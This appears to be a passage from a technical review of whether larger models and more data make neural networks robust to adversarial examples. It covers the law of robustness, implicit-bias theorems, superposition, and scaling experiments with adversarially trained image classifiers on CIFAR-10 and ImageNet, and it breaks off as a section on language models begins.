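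Measurements of how the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training changes with the amount of data appear to conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this loss shrinks on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when data are scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduces it when data are plentiful. Both could be right, because in the linear model of Chen and colleagues, the gap first widens and then closes as data are added if the adversary is weak. The two groups may have observed different parts of such a curve.

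### Which conflicts scale could remove

More data should remove a conflict caused by too few examples. In the three-coordinate example, even ordinary training finds the robust rule once the data determine all the weights. Larger models should remove a conflict that arises because the candidate models are too simple to include one that is both robust and accurate. Raghunathan and colleagues trace this case to a 2019 paper by Nakkiran. Overly simple models are probably not the main problem for modern networks, which can fit even randomly labelled images perfectly.

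Because of concentration of measure, a model that makes any errors at all has some near every input, so scale helps much less with these errors.

When accuracy depends on features that an adversary can reverse, scale alone makes the problem worse, because a model that uses those features more fully becomes both more accurate and easier to attack. Scale might still help by improving how well a model extracts robust evidence. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues $p$ is fixed, but in photographs the robust evidence, such as the shape of an animal, may be hard to extract, and a larger model may extract more of it. If the strong feature were right 99.9% of the time instead of 95%, the limit on robust accuracy for a classifier with 99.9% standard accuracy would rise from 1.9% to 99.9%. The developer would also have to train for robustness, because ordinary training would still use fragile features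 wherever they added accuracy.

If an allowed perturbation changes the right answer, no amount of scaling removes the conflict between robustness and accuracy, and only a smaller perturbation set will. This conflict can't arise in Go because the rules determine the value of every position, so perfect play would be both accurate and robust.

For small changes to photographs, an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy could plausibly explain the last few percentage points of accuracy that robust networks lose. It explains poorly why ordinary networks fail on almost every attacked image, since adversarial training prevents many of those failures while reducing accuracy by a much smaller amount.

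## Theorems on model size and on what training finds

Robustness may also require a larger model than accuracy does, as Mądry and colleagues suggested. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved the *law of robustness*, which estimates how much larger the model has to be.

### The law of robustness

The law concerns the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, and a small $L$ guarantees robustness. For example, if a network outputs 1 on one class and $-1$ on the other and has $L = 2$, an adversary has to move an input by at least $1/2$ before the output reaches 0.

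Take $n$ training examples whose inputs are lists of $d$ numbers, scaled to a typical length of about 1, and whose labels $y$ lie between $-1$ and 1. The labels contain noise, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of $y$ that remains once the input is known. On new inputs no function can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$, so a model whose training error is $\sigma^2-\varepsilon$ or less has memorized some of the noise. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, restates with explicit constants, is that such a model with $p$ parameters has

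$$L \;\gtrsim\; \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting the examples at all takes about $n$ parameters, but with only that many, $L$ is of order $\sqrt d$. A smooth fit, with $L$ of order 1, needs about $nd$.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so $nd$ is about $1.5\times10^8$. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is $\sqrt{4.2}$, or about 2, for a network with 36.5 million parameters, and 55 for one with 50,000.

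The proof uses *isoperimetry*, a form of concentration of measure. A distribution satisfies it if, for some constant $c$, every function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is close to its average on nearly all inputs:

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)} .$$

With $c=1$ and $d=3{,}072$, a function with $L=1$ typically differs from its average by about 0.02, so it can hardly output 1 on some inputs and $-1$ on many others.

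Suppose now that the labels are coin flips, and consider one fixed function. To fit the labels, its deviations from its average must correlate with them across the $n$ inputs. Each deviation is of size $L/\sqrt d$, so the chance of a fit of quality $\varepsilon$ is at most about $e^{-nd\varepsilon^2/L^2}$, ignoring constants. Rounding the $p$ parameters to a fine grid leaves about $e^{p\log W}$ noticeably different functions in the model class, where $W$ depends on the size of the weights and the fineness of the grid. It is very unlikely that any of them fits unless $p\log W$ is at least about $nd\varepsilon^2/L^2$, and solving this condition for $L$ gives the law.

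The law is a reason to scale, because below a certain size no training method can produce a smooth fit. But it only sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant $L$, and a network with a trillion parameters can still have an $L$ far above it.

### What the bound means for real models

Photographs don't satisfy isoperimetry when $d$ is the number of pixel values. A picture's overall brightness, suitably scaled, has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet it varies widely between photographs instead of staying within 0.02 of its average. The relevant dimension is the number of ways the data can vary independently. Enlarging MNIST's digits to make "Big MNIST" adds many dimensions but no variety. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out that if realistic images lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the dimension of that surface replaces $d$. If this intrinsic dimension were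 30 for CIFAR-10, $nd$ would be only 1.5 million. A network with 36.5 million parameters would then be more than 20 times as large as the law requires, and something other than size would have to explain its fragility.

The noise condition weakens the bound further. Since $\varepsilon$ can't exceed $\sigma^2$, the law gives no bound when the input determines the label. If 1% of the labels are wrong, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.04, and the CIFAR-10 figure of 2 shrinks to 0.08. Peter's explicit version also divides by 512. These constants are probably far from the best possible, but for now we can use the law only to learn how the required size grows, not whether a particular network is large enough.

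It is also doubtful that the law applies to language models. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the law may help explain these models, since they consider them large enough to fit their training data almost perfectly. But Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on most of its text only once has little opportunity to memorize the noise in it.

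### Weaker assumptions about weights and data

Counting functions by rounding their parameters works only if the weights are bounded. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, July 2026) proves that two-layer networks obey the law however large their weights are, up to one logarithmic factor. A two-layer network with $m$ hidden units has about $md$ parameters, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{n/m}$, and a smooth fit needs roughly one unit per example. The theorem assumes inputs from a sphere or a normal distribution and piecewise-linear activation functions such as ReLU.

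Shmalo counts functions instead of weights. A ReLU unit bends the network's output along one flat surface, and at a typical point on that surface no other unit bends it. The change in slope there comes from that unit alone, so if the network has Lipschitz constant $L$, no unit can change the slope by more than $2L$, whatever the original weights were.

The same argument gives a bound that depends on the number of distinct bends instead of the number of units. If training leaves most of a wide network's units redundant, the network's Lipschitz constant has the same lower bound as a small network's.

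In November 2026, Peter relaxed the isoperimetry assumption so that the law covers log-concave data, which can have heavier tails than a normal distribution, for example when each coordinate follows a two-sided exponential distribution. The original bound still holds for such data up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$, and a proof of the KLS conjecture in convex geometry, announced in 2026, removes that factor. But the bound holds in this form only when a complexity term, roughly $p$ times a logarithm, is at most $61n$. The CIFAR-10 network with 36.5 million parameters exceeds that limit more than tenfold. For much larger models, the bound falls like $1/p$ instead of $1/\sqrt p$, so the size required for a smooth fit drops from order $nd$ to order $n\sqrt d$. Peter shows that this weaker bound is the best possible, up to a constant, for some log-concave data and extremely large models.

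In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) had already dropped the concentration assumption and required only bounded inputs. Their bound for models with $p$ parameters has order $\sqrt{n/p}$, without the factor $d$. They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for models of any size, but $n^{1/d}$ is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10. The claim that smoothness takes $d$ times as many parameters therefore depends heavily on how the data are distributed.

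### Average distance to the boundary

A large Lipschitz constant means only that a function is steep somewhere, perhaps far from any realistic input. It is also a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any predictions.

In March 2026, von Berg and colleagues proved a version of the law that avoids both problems. They define a classifier's *stability* as the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted label changes. Suppose a classifier's training error is at least $\varepsilon$ below the lowest error that any classifier in its class achieves on new data. If $p\ge n$, its stability is then at most of order

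$$\frac1\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}},$$

apart from a second term of order $1/\sqrt d$ that matters only for the smaller models. With about $n$ parameters, the average input is therefore within about $1/\sqrt d$ of the boundary, and a stability of order 1 requires about $nd$ parameters. This conclusion is more useful than a bound on the steepest slope because it concerns typical inputs.

The theorem assumes isoperimetric data and a finite class of classifiers, where $p$ is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. For networks with continuous weights, von Berg and colleagues prove a similar law about the margin between the scores of different labels. They also found that stability rose with width on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their theorem is consistent with this increase but doesn't predict it, because it only limits how stable a model of a given size can be.

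### Fitting noise under attack

Bubeck and Sellke left open how the law relates to robust generalization, meaning whether a low robust loss on the training set carries over to new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, February 2026) addresses this question. If a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ has a squared training error of $e$, an adversary who moves inputs by up to $\rho$ can raise that error to at most $(\sqrt e+L\rho)^2$. On new inputs, the error is at least $\sigma^2$ even without an adversary. With $\sigma^2=0.04$, a perfect fit and $L\rho=0.1$, the robust loss is at most 0.01 on the training set and at least 0.04 on new data. A smooth model that has memorized noise therefore looks more robust on the training set than it is on new data.

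More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on $L$ from this gap for any distribution on a bounded set. The bound is still of order $n^{1/d}$ over all bounded functions with a given Lipschitz constant. For functions with low loss, it also depends on the adversary's radius $\rho$. Because $n^{1/d}$ is close to 1 in high dimensions, the result gives little information about large images.

*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that memorizing noise does harm under attack however large the model is. The paper assumes a smooth true function, inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube and normally distributed noise. Without an adversary, the best method that passes exactly through every training point learns as fast as the best method of any kind. But an adversary can move a new input onto the nearby training point with the largest noise,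 where the method has to reproduce that noise. More data can make this worse by bringing more training points within reach. The largest noise value among 100 training points is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, and among 10,000 it is about 4. A method avoids this damage if it fits the training points only loosely.

This probably explains little of the fragility of image classifiers, because the distances that Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured suggest that an adversary can rarely reach a training image with a different label. But Peng and Yang's result suggests a way around the law of robustness, which applies only to models that fit noise. A model that doesn't fit the noise may need far fewer than $nd$ parameters. For example, the averaging classifier for Schmidt's Gaussian clouds has only $d$ weights and becomes robust with enough data.

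### Gradient training can miss robust networks

A large network can fit the same training set in many ways, and gradient descent favors some of them over others. Researchers call this tendency *implicit bias*. For two-layer ReLU networks with the standard logistic loss, they have worked out what it favors. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, its weights $\theta$ keep growing, and their direction approaches a solution of

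$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $N_\theta(x)$ is the network's output. Roughly speaking, training looks for the smallest weights that give every example an output of at least 1 with the right sign. It may end at a point that meets the first-order conditions for this problem without being the best solution.

One would expect a large margin to mean robustness, as it does for linear classifiers. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that for two-layer networks it can mean the opposite. In their simplest example there are $d$ training inputs, and input $x_i$ has the value $\sqrt d$ in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Half the labels are $+1$ and half are $-1$. Consider two networks with one unit per example:

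$$N(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\frac{2\,x_i\cdot x}{d}-1\Big),\qquad N'(x)=\sum_i y_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\Big(\frac{x_i\cdot x}{d}\Big).$$

Both networks give exactly the right output on every training input. In $N$, the $-1$ keeps all but one unit off, and they stay off until an adversary moves the input by $\sqrt d/2$. In $N'$, those units are exactly at their threshold, so a tiny change to the input is enough to switch them on.

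For $d=10{,}000$, each input has length 100. An adversary can take an input with label $+1$ and add 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to the other class. This raises each corresponding unit by only 0.0004, but together these changes lower the output of $N'$ by 2, from $1$ to $-1$. The perturbation has length 2.8, whereas $N$ withstands any perturbation shorter than 50. Yet $N'$ has the smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the problem that training approximately solves.

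The general theorem covers training inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another, which limits their number to $d$. A robust network exists with one unit per example. But every network that gradient training can converge to is fragile, at any width. A single perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, makes the network misclassify every training example. In experiments with random labels, Vardi and colleagues varied the width from 100 to 8,000 units and found almost no change in the size of the perturbation needed.

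Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and much larger training sets. Their data form $k$ well-separated clusters, each with a single label. A network with one unit per cluster is both accurate and robust. Gradient training finds an accurate network once the training set covers all the clusters, but if both labels are common, an adversary can fool it with a shift about $\sqrt k$ times shorter than the distance between clusters. With 1,000 clusters, that is about 30 times shorter, ignoring constants. Near any input, the robust network responds to only one cluster's direction, while the trained network responds to all $k$ directions, so an adversary can push along all of them at once.

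This fragility does not come from the data, since even the nearest-neighbor rule is robust on them when the clusters are tight. Frei and colleagues conclude that even if robustness requires many parameters, implicit bias can prevent a network with that many from becoming robust. Peter mentions related work from 2023 by Bombari and colleagues, in which networks with a fixed random first layer were non-robust at every size, while another simplified type of network reached the law's bound once $p$ was about $nd$.

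These theorems about gradient training cover only two-layer networks, infinitely small training steps and nearly perpendicular inputs or clusters. They also describe where training ends up if it continues indefinitely. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far beyond normal practice. Still, the theorems provide clear counterexamples to the idea that a larger model and more data will eventually make ordinary training robust. The robust network is easy to write down for these tasks, so the obstacle is the training method.

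### Superposition and wider models

Some interpretability researchers, who study what networks compute internally, propose that adversarial examples come from *superposition*. A layer with $w$ dimensions has room for only $w$ perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than $w$ features, such as fur or wheels, if their directions overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm on ordinary inputs, where few features are present at once. But an adversary can change many features slightly so that their small effects on one target feature add up.

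A short calculation shows how much this helps the adversary. If a layer represents $F$ features as directions of length 1, the average squared overlap between two of them is at least $(F-w)/\big(w(F-1)\big)$. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, that makes a typical overlap about 0.2. An adversary who changes the other features by a total length of $\delta$ can therefore shift a typical target feature by about

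$$\delta\sqrt{F/w-1},$$

which is $2\delta$ here, compared with $0.2\delta$ through a single overlapping feature. The network can use thresholds to suppress small shifts, but not arbitrarily large ones.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, superposition increased and the networks became easier to attack, except for a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In one comparison, the overlaps were on average twice as large in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

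Gorton and Lewis couldn't control superposition in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they could only test whether adversarial training changes it. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity down into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. A multi-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. This evidence is indirect, since activity could be easier to reconstruct for other reasons. The network $N'$ is fragile even though the directions of its units are all perpendicular, so superposition isn't necessary for fragility. Gorton and Lewis allow that fragility may have other causes.

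In the superposition account, the effect of width on robustness depends on how many features the network learns. If a network keeps 100 features while its width grows from 20 to 50, the factor $\sqrt{F/w-1}$ falls from 2 to 1, and at a width of 100 it reaches zero. If the number of features grows in proportion to the width, the factor doesn't change. Ordinary training favors adding features, because each useful one lowers the average loss and the overlaps add little loss on ordinary inputs. So width alone should add little robustness while there are useful features left to learn.

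Adversarial training penalizes the overlaps, and a wider network can reduce them while losing fewer features, so extra width should help more under adversarial training than under ordinary training. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition lets a network imitate a much larger one, so becoming robust means losing some of this capacity. A robust network would then have to be larger than an equally accurate ordinary one, much as the law of robustness requires for smooth fits. Their experiments varied how rare the features were and the training method, but not the width, so they don't test these predictions.

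## Experiments with image classifiers

Since 2020, researchers have mostly tested the robustness of image classifiers in the same way, so small and large models can be compared, with and without adversarial training.

### The standard test

On CIFAR-10, the adversary may change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, about 3%. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the limit is 4/255. Testers run AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. Two follow the gradient in many small steps and differ in how they measure the network's error. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help, so it works even when the gradients are useless. A model's robust accuracy is the share of test images it classifies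 correctly despite all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by this number.

Nobody tunes AutoAttack to a particular model, which makes results comparable, but it can miss weaknesses as a result. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) also warns that testers who use a single perturbation size can mistake a failed attack for robustness.

### Pretrained models without adversarial training

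*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on scale alone. It compared 36 pretrained classifiers with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Instead of AutoAttack, it used six broader kinds of image change: random shifts in colour and brightness, two kinds of semi-transparent geometric masks, manipulations with objects from another image collection, common corruptions such as noise, and artistic renditions of the same classes. The changes could be any size as long as the picture kept its meaning.

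On average, models trained on ten times as many images had an attack success rate 3.2 percentage points lower. For ten times as many parameters, the difference was 13.4 points. But the larger models had usually also seen more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both quantities together. For $n$ training images and $p$ parameters, they found

$$\text{attack success rate (\%)} \approx 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10} n - 12.53\log_{10} p .$$

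Under this formula, increasing the training set from 1.2 million to 22 billion images at a fixed model size would lower the rate by only about 2 points. The formula can't hold far beyond the models tested, because with a billion training images it gives a rate of zero at about 45 billion parameters. The separate effects of data and parameters are also rather uncertain, because there are only 36 models and the larger ones tend to be trained on more images.

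The quality of the data seemed to matter more than the amount. The most robust model was the largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images. The attacks succeeded on 10.3% of the images it had first classified correctly. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images were nearly as robust. Most versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures from the web with their captions, were less robust than the size of their training sets would predict. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect this is because web data are noisy. Still, within a single CLIP architecture, more data almost always improved robustness.

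Six people also classified images covered by one of the masks. They stayed above 93% accuracy even when the mask was at its most opaque, while the best models misclassified about 13% of the images that people got right. Fine-tuning ResNet50, an old and fairly small network, on masked images brought it close to human performance, but this large gain didn't carry over to masks in new colours.

The colour shifts in these attacks are random, and every model faces the same corruptions and artistic renditions, so the trend describes average performance on altered images, not on alterations chosen to fool a particular model. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient-based attacks to future work. Ordinary training does far worse under AutoAttack, which searches for alterations that fool the model being tested. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential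 misalignment*, report 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues had also measured 0% robust accuracy after adding 500,000 images to ordinary training.

### Scaling up adversarial training

Adversarial training does produce robustness on the standard test, so the next question is how fast it improves with scale. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 to find out. The networks had 36 to 266 million parameters. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the number of attack steps, the loss and the length of training, and gave some networks an extra million synthetic images from a generative model. For the best network at each level of compute, robust accuracy was proportional to

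$$(\text{compute})^{0.01}.$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. If this trend continued, getting from 60% to 90% would require more than $10^{17}$ times as much compute, and even an exponent of 0.015 would require several hundred billion times as much. The experiments covered only a hundredfold range of compute, so these extrapolations are unreliable, but the gains within that range were clearly small.

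Synthetic images made scaling work noticeably better. Results had depended heavily on the choice of loss and on whether the developers averaged the network's weights over the course of training. Adding synthetic images made these choices matter less and model size matter more. The details of training still made a big difference. One published recipe had reached 63.58%, but Debenedetti and colleagues got only 59.92% from it despite careful checking. This gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

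Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, then scaled up the data as well. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and almost never showed a network the same image twice. They also used image generators of different quality. With $p$ parameters and $n$ training images, their main formula for the loss is

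$$L = \frac{A}{p^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{n^{\beta}} + E .$$

$E$ is the loss that remains no matter how large the network and dataset become. Both $B$ and $E$ are higher when the synthetic images are less realistic.

According to the formula, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the images are realistic, as DeepMind had found for language models with Chinchilla. With poor images, most of the extra compute should go into a larger network, since more images of the same kind add little. The formula also suggested that earlier leading networks were too large for the amount of data they used. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters on more images, using the same compute as a leading network with 267 million parameters. Robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run used 500 million training samples and reached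 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The best earlier model had reached 71.07% robust accuracy.

According to the formula, robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfectly realistic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scaling in this way, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. That is about a billion times the compute used for their best network. Robust accuracy would rise by less than two percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is close to what Debenedetti and colleagues found at lower accuracies. An extrapolation over nine powers of ten could easily be wrong, but robustness improves slowly with compute in both results.

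### Images that also fool people

Some of the permitted pixel changes alter what a CIFAR-10 picture shows, which could explain why the predicted ceiling is below 100%. These pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and changing every pixel by 3% can make a blurry horse look like something else. To see how often this happens, three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network misclassified.

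On average, the three people labelled about 64% of these difficult images correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If the people had labelled all the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would have been 90.46%, very close to the fitted ceiling. Using all four sets of answers, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

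Adversarial images that also look like the wrong class to people appear mainly when the attacked network is already robust. An ordinary network changes its answer in response to tiny alterations that mean nothing to a person. A robust network resists most of those, so the attack has to make the picture look more like another class, and sometimes people see the resemblance too.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for only about 28% of the network's errors. The comparison favours people, because the attacks targeted only the network. Three judges from the same research team are also too few for a precise estimate of human accuracy, so its close match with the fitted ceiling may be partly luck.

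### The current record and the loss of clean accuracy

The highest CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, 75.28%, came without more scale. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, modified the network that Bartoldson and colleagues had trained, without training it further. They computed the average of each internal feature over the training set. Whenever a feature comes close to its average, the modified network uses the average instead. This removes small variations that carry little information but that an attacker can exploit. It raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The same method raised the best ImageNet result on RobustBench from 59.56% to 62.12%.

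These gains may be overstated. When the network replaces a feature with its average, no gradient passes through that feature, which could make AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks less effective. AutoAttack also includes a random patch attack that doesn't use gradients, but attacks of that kind are usually weaker.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, still listed 75.28% as the highest figure in July 2026 and noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. The leaderboard doesn't reflect all the work on larger datasets, however. Adversarially training a very large vision transformer on more than a billion web images beat the previous record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 points. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses adversarial training both to pretrain CLIP and then to train a model that answers questions about images. The small gains on CIFAR-10 may therefore not be typical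 of larger and more varied data.

To measure how much ordinary accuracy models lose in exchange for robustness, Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards with normally trained ones. For 90 of them, a normally trained model with exactly the same architecture had a published result. The table shows the average drop in ordinary accuracy for these 90 models and the highest robust accuracy on each leaderboard, which in all four cases belongs to a model that Amini and colleagues modified. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

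| Test | Exact matches | Mean loss of clean accuracy | Highest robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each pixel up to 8/255 | 41 | 7.92 points | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, total length of change up to 0.5 | 9 | 4.04 points | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, each pixel up to 8/255 | 10 | 13.96 points | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, each pixel up to 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 points | 62.12% |

These averages include many old models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models in the first row's test average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 models tested. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. But even the best robust models are well behind the best ordinary ones, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

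The comparison is not fully controlled. Bunzel took the accuracies of ordinary models from many different papers, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had additional training data. With equal data, the loss in accuracy could well be larger. A developer choosing between two versions of a model would need to train both the same way.

### Do robust models see as people do?

A model can resist small changes to photographs and still assign very different images to a class than people would. Salvatore and colleagues measured this difference in March 2026. They considered all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To draw examples from this set, they started with random noise and changed it step by step until the network was confident that it was a cat. They did this many times and estimated how many independent directions the resulting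 images varied in. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. If the images vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $k$.

Real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have a ratio of about 10. For images that an ordinary network classifies confidently, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and most of these images look like pure noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call this "exponential misalignment" because volume grows exponentially with dimension. They also found it in CLIP, despite its enormous training set. At CLIP's normal image size, the ratio was above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, and a caption of random letters gave about the same value as "a photo of a bedroom".

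They argue that this explains adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly all directions comes close to every image. In their simplified model, the set is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the space of $D$-dimensional images, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Each direction in which the ellipsoid does not extend adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image, so the total is roughly

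$$\frac{D-d}{6},$$

plus a term for how far the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. For $D=3{,}072$, the squared distance is about 500 when $d$ is small and about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. Two random images have a squared distance of 512.

The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional classes, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 CIFAR-10 networks and again on ImageNet. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250, which is 25 times that of real photographs. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, some of the images generated from noise were recognizable as dogs, deer or horses.

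This correlation is weaker evidence of causation than it looks. If a small change to random noise makes a network confident, the resulting images are still mostly noise, which varies in all directions. The sampling method would therefore give fragile networks a high dimension almost automatically. Robust networks are also less confident in general, typically 60% to 70% on test images they classify correctly, so a 90% threshold selects a narrower set of images for them. The results do show that even the most robust networks confidently recognize objects in images where people see none.

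Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers with robust accuracies between 42% and 62%. For each pair of classifiers, they searched the output of an image generator for pictures that the two assigned to different classes with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". This gave 1,008 pictures that were strange but looked like objects, which avoided the problem of meaningless noise. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each picture.

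The people mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Each classifier, tested on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree, matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The design makes the average about 50%, because the two classifiers in a pair always disagree and a person can agree with only one of them. The informative result is that no classifier did much better than the others. If one of the four had categorized the pictures as people do, it would have scored around 86% and the others would have scored lower.

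Pictures that targeted other models were easier. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 more models from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures. On average, the models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Agreement with people was not significantly related to model size, clean accuracy, or accuracy under attack. However, the study could have missed a moderate relation because it tested only 17 models, all among the most robust available.

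Adversarial training controls a model's answers only for images very close to natural photographs, and these pictures are well outside that range. The disagreement is therefore not a failure on the standard test. But an attacker who isn't limited to small pixel changes can use such pictures, and Reznik and colleagues don't expect higher RobustBench scores alone to solve the problem.

### Shortage of data or conflict with accuracy?

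The scaling of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is largely consistent with the theory that a shortage of data limits robustness. At equal compute, a smaller network trained on more images beat a network more than three times its size. A shortage of data would also explain why Debenedetti and colleagues gained little from increasing compute, since they never used more than a million synthetic images. Schmidt and colleagues' earlier experiments on subsets of real datasets also supported this explanation. But the theorems about data shortage concern tasks where enough examples bring robust error close to zero. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts about 10% robust error even with unlimited realistic images, so something other than a shortage of data must cause the remaining error.

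The invalid images suggest that this limit arises because some permitted changes alter the right answer, which puts robustness and accuracy in conflict. If an attack makes a picture of a deer look convincingly like a bird, the benchmark still counts "bird" as an error. More scale can't fix that, but testers could remove such pictures from the benchmark.

It is much less clear why robust models lose accuracy on clean images. They may have to give up fragile features that help on ordinary inputs, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. They may also have too few examples to learn a robust rule that is just as accurate, as in the three-coordinate example of Raghunathan and colleagues. CIFAR-100 fits both explanations. It has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but only a tenth as many per class, which would make a shortage of data worse. More of its classes also resemble each other, making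 it easier for an adversary to make the evidence favor the wrong class.

Later progress shows that early robust models had not reached an unavoidable limit. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' network beats Mądry and colleagues' by about 30 points in robust accuracy and 6 in clean accuracy.

The complete failure of ordinary training under AutoAttack doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, since useful but fragile features, the biases of gradient descent, or a computational barrier to robust learning would each produce it. These experiments are also a poor test of the law of robustness. That law concerns models that memorize noisy labels, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed their networks nearly every image only once. Amini and colleagues improved robustness without new data or a larger network, which suggests that better methods could still help at the present scale.

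A more decisive experiment would train ordinary and robust networks of the same design on the same synthetic images, in increasing numbers. If the gap in clean accuracy shrank towards zero, the cause was a shortage of data. If the gap levelled off above zero while the robust networks still fitted their training images well, a real conflict between robustness and accuracy would be the more likely explanation.

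## Experiments with language models

Developers often release a language model in several sizes trained in much the same way, which helps researchers isolate the effect of size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used two such families for the first large public study of how robustness changes with scale. The ten Pythia models have 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (word pieces) of public text. The study also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are newer and much more capable and were trained on up to 18 trillion tokens.

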